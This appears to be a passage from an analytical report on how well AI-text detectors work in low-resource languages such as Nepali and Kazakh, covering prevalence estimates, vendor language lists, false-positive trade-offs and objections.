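| Languages on the page | Pages with AI text, August 2026 | Rise per year since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% | 10.8 points |
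| English and another language | 20.2% | 9.2 points |
| No English | 17.0% | 4.8 points |

AI text is therefore common outside English, but only about half as common as on English pages. The last row combines every other language, from French to Amharic, so the share in any one of them could be much higher or lower.

These estimates also depend on AI-text detectors, the tools whose accuracy is in question. Visokay and colleagues used a statistical model to correct for the detectors' mistakes. A simple version of such a correction is:

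true share = (flagged share − F) / (D − F)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of Nepali web pages and has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages. If it catches 70% of AI-written pages, about 13% of all the pages are AI-written. If it catches only 15%, the share is about 64%.

Visokay and colleagues used a benchmark with nine languages to estimate a single detection rate for each detector across all non-English text. If a detector misses a larger share of AI text in Nepali than in those nine languages, their method would underestimate how common AI text is in Nepali.

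A lower share of AI text on non-English pages doesn't refute the argument either. On the multilingual benchmark, Binoculars caught only 15.1% of AI texts outside English, so the team didn't use it on non-English pages. At that rate, it would miss AI text on 14.4% of those pages (17.0% × 0.849). It would miss the same share of English-only pages only if its detection rate in English were as low as 56%.

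More undetected AI text doesn't necessarily mean more harm, because much of it may be accurate and openly published. Erdocia and Walsh note that researchers disagree about how much generative AI changes the problem of misinformation. Some think the fears are exaggerated, because the supply of false content never limited its influence.

### Which languages commercial detectors list

The companies' own pages show large gaps in coverage. In the table, Chinese counts as one language, even where a company lists simplified and traditional Chinese separately.

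| Company | Languages listed | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Nepali, Sinhala, Amharic, Kazakh, Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | 7 | No | No | No | None |
| GPTZero | 24 | No | No | No | None |
| Copyleaks | 29 | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Originality.ai | 30 | Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Pangram | 22 | Yes | No | On another page | None |

The language lists for five AI-text detectors include neither Swahili nor any other language that originated in sub-Saharan Africa. The lists come from Turnitin's help page, GPTZero's support page of September 2026, Copyleaks' *AI Detection Supported Languages*, Originality.ai's help page *Multiple Languages*, and the *Pangram 3.1* model card (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026).

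Some of the language lists are uncertain. Pangram's *Multilingual AI Detector*, a marketing page, lists 24 languages, adding Persian, Urdu and Vietnamese but leaving out Norwegian. Pangram has since released newer versions, including 4.1. Originality.ai has also replaced its older multilingual model with one that identifies the language automatically.

Even a language that a detector supports may get a weaker service than English. Turnitin supports Spanish, Japanese, Arabic, Dutch, German and Turkish as well as English, but it checks for signs of paraphrasing software only in English. A student who runs a chatbot's Turkish essay through such software may therefore be harder to catch than one who does the same in English.

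People sometimes use a detector in languages it doesn't officially support. Emi and colleagues write that Pangram "can work effectively" in languages outside its official list, and they invite customers to request an evaluation. Until someone evaluates it in Nepali, a university that relies on this claim to check Nepali text is using an untested tool. *AI Content Search Module by StrikePlagiarism.com* (2025), a sponsored article, advertises a detector for more than 100 languages, but that claim doesn't show how often the detector is wrong in each one.

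The premise that tools are missing, untested or weaker in low-resource languages is less convincing for some other tools. Signed provenance records work equally well in any language, and one safety filter did almost as well on machine-translated Sinhala requests as on English ones. The main tests of watermarks added during generation left out Nepali, Sinhala and Amharic, so whether these watermarks are weaker in those languages is untested.

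### Who else might notice a problem

Moderators, fact-checkers and ordinary readers can find errors and misuse without a detector, but many languages have few people doing this work. Erdocia and Walsh report second-hand that one large video platform had more than 15,000 moderators for English, fewer than ten for some official EU languages and none for Irish. Leaked Facebook documents reportedly showed that 87% of one platform's budget for classifying misinformation went to English.

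Fact-checkers in Ireland found an Irish-language news site belonging to Pravda, a pro-Russian disinformation network that copies its content into dozens of languages. Nobody was systematically monitoring Irish-language content, and they found the site by sharing information informally. The case supports the argument, since a less visible site might have escaped notice, but it also shows that people can discover an operation without specialised software. Nearly all Irish speakers also read English, so they have more ways to check a story than someone who reads only Amharic.

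Some organisations are building their own tools. *Fighting fake news with AI* (Ismail, 2026) describes Dubawa AI, which a team at the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development in Abuja, Nigeria, is developing to help journalists and the public check claims, especially about Africa. Fact-checkers often don't need to know whether AI wrote a claim. For the Nepali post about a failing bank, contacting the bank and its regulator would be more useful than running a detector.

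BLUFF contains thousands of fact-checks in German, few in Sinhala and none in Nepali or Amharic, which suggests that fact-checking is uneven across languages. But BLUFF isn't a complete list of fact-checkers, so it doesn't show that Nepal or Ethiopia has none.

Large language models could also help. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models a document and asked them who had written it. On 36,427 documents, the best models were about as accurate as specialised detectors, and they explained their answers. In a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the words rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. The low scores of the small models in BLUFF are therefore weak evidence of what the best current models could do in Nepali.

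Desai and colleagues excluded all non-English texts when they measured false positives, because they suspected that some of the supposedly human writing involved machine translation. A Nepali editor who uses one of these models to check a story therefore can't assume that its very low false-positive rate in English also holds in Nepali.

### Readers may notice bad writing

One objection, which is sometimes true, is that AI writes low-resource languages badly enough for readers to recognise it. Ozaman removed 60 machine-written Kazakh texts that mixed Cyrillic with another script within a single word, and 38 of them came from one Gemini model. Erdocia and Walsh mention machine-translated financial scams in obviously non-standard Irish.

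The best figure for Kazakh comes from a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, which Ozaman cites. People were right 79.67% of the time on 300 pairs of texts from Wikipedia and GPT-4o. If their task was to pick the machine-written text in each pair, guessing would give 50%, and their result would be roughly comparable to an AUC of 0.80. That is better than the highest AUC among the five public detectors on Ozaman's Kazakh texts (0.650) but worse than the AUC of Binoculars with Gemma 4 (0.931), though the comparison is rough because the texts were different.

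A teacher usually sees one essay, without a human-written text on the same topic for comparison. If teachers correctly identified 79.67% of human essays and the same share of machine-written ones, and 5% of all essays were machine-written, only about 17% of the essays they suspected would actually be machine-written.

Awkward writing can also mislead readers. In Ozaman's final check, 7 of 48 machine-written passages read like machine translation, but so did 5 of 52 passages labelled human. Some of those "human" passages may have been translations, but a teacher who treated this style as proof of cheating would still risk accusing honest writers. Native Hindi speakers in Agrahari and colleagues' study often disagreed about whether a person or a machine had written a text, even though Hindi has far more digital text than Kazakh.

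Readers will probably find it harder to spot AI text as models improve. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may write better Kazakh. Fluent text can also be wrong, and a reader may trust medical advice in fluent Amharic that gives the wrong dose.

### Training on many languages may close the gap

Another objection is that multilingual training will solve the problem without a separate detector for each language. In BLUFF, training on all the languages together removed the average disadvantage of low-resource languages. *Learning Transformation-Induced Representational Differences for Multilingual AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) introduces two methods that alter a text without changing its meaning, then use the resulting shift in a model's internal representation to detect whether the text is AI-generated. Across 13 datasets in 11 languages, including low-resource ones, the methods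 did better than earlier ones and worked on text from unfamiliar models.

These results are good evidence that the gap isn't permanent, but they don't give a university in Nepal a detector with a known error rate on its own students' writing. The Kazakh study showed that a detector can rank texts almost perfectly and still wrongly flag many honest writers because of where its threshold is set.

Companies may also report multilingual results in a way that hides this problem. Gillham (2026), in *Introducing Originality.ai 5.0 and 5.0 Max*, describes the company's own test of its detector on 30,000 texts in 30 languages, half of them human-written. The larger version had an F1 of 93.07% for AI text. Detectors with very different error rates could get this score:

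| Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87% | 93% |
| 7% | 93% | 93% |
| 15% | 100% | 93% |

A university couldn't tell from the F1 score whether the detector would flag none of its honest students or one in seven. For English, Gillham reports that the detector correctly passed more than 99.9% of human texts in a set of 25,996 student essays. Customers who use other languages need the same figure for each language.

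A university could also translate Nepali essays into English and use an English detector. In older tests, translation made detectors flag more human texts. Newer detectors may do better. In *Pangram 3.3*, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report one false positive (0.17%) among 600 academic texts that had gone through Google Translate. They don't say which languages Google translated from or into, or how much AI text the detector catches after translation.

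### Detectors make mistakes in English too

One objection is that if detectors are unreliable in English, speakers of other languages may lose little by not having them. This objection was stronger in 2023, when seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays by Chinese students as AI-written. Gillham lists company tests in which Pangram now flags none of these essays and Originality.ai flags at most one of 91. However, the essays have been public for years, and Emi and colleagues warn that companies can train their detectors on public benchmarks.

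Larger tests also show low error rates in English. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 human texts that Desai and colleagues used, and the language model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. A Pangram employee co-wrote the study, but the result agrees with *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, which found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". GPTZero's false-positive rate was about ten times higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results, so the rate a university sees depends on the settings it chooses.

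English detectors still perform poorly on texts that combine human and AI writing. Gillham, who runs a competing company, reports that Pangram 4 labelled 77.6% of 1,000 such texts as human, although Pangram is designed to ignore light AI editing. A flag also doesn't prove who wrote a text. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had not announced a decision when Visokay and colleagues wrote about the case.

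These problems justify caution in any language, but they don't defeat the argument that more goes unnoticed in low-resource languages than in English. Better English detectors widen that gap unless detectors in other languages improve too.

### A bad detector may be worse than none

The last objection is that having no detector may be better than having one that accuses honest writers. Whether this is right depends on the detector's error rates and on how bad each kind of mistake is. A school benefits from a detector only if:

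p × D × b > (1 − p) × F × c

Here p is the share of essays written by machine, D is the detection rate, and F is the false-positive rate. The school also has to choose values for b, the benefit of catching a machine-written essay, and c, the harm of accusing an honest student.

If 5% of essays are machine-written, Fakespot's error rates in Kazakh would make it worth using only if missing one of those essays were more than about 14 times as bad as falsely accusing a student. Few schools would accept that. Ozaman's own detector, AINA-KK-Det, would be worth using as long as a false accusation were less than about five times as bad as a missed essay.

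If a school considered a false accusation ten times as bad, even AINA-KK-Det would do more harm than good. Its false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.9% to about 0.4%, with the same detection rate. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, the school would need to test around 700 human-written essays without a false flag.

For many schools, Turnitin's refusal to score a Nepali essay is better than an unreliable score. But teachers can still use unsuitable tools, such as a public detector or a chatbot, and the student may never learn how the teacher reached a decision. A university without a tested detector would protect students better by telling staff not to use any, and by asking students for drafts or talking to them about their work when it has doubts.

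The objection applies mainly when a tool is used to accuse individuals. Researchers who want to know how much Nepali web text comes from AI can use an imperfect detector, provided they measure its error rates in Nepali and correct for them. Moderation is a third case, because without a classifier, threats can stay online until someone reports them.
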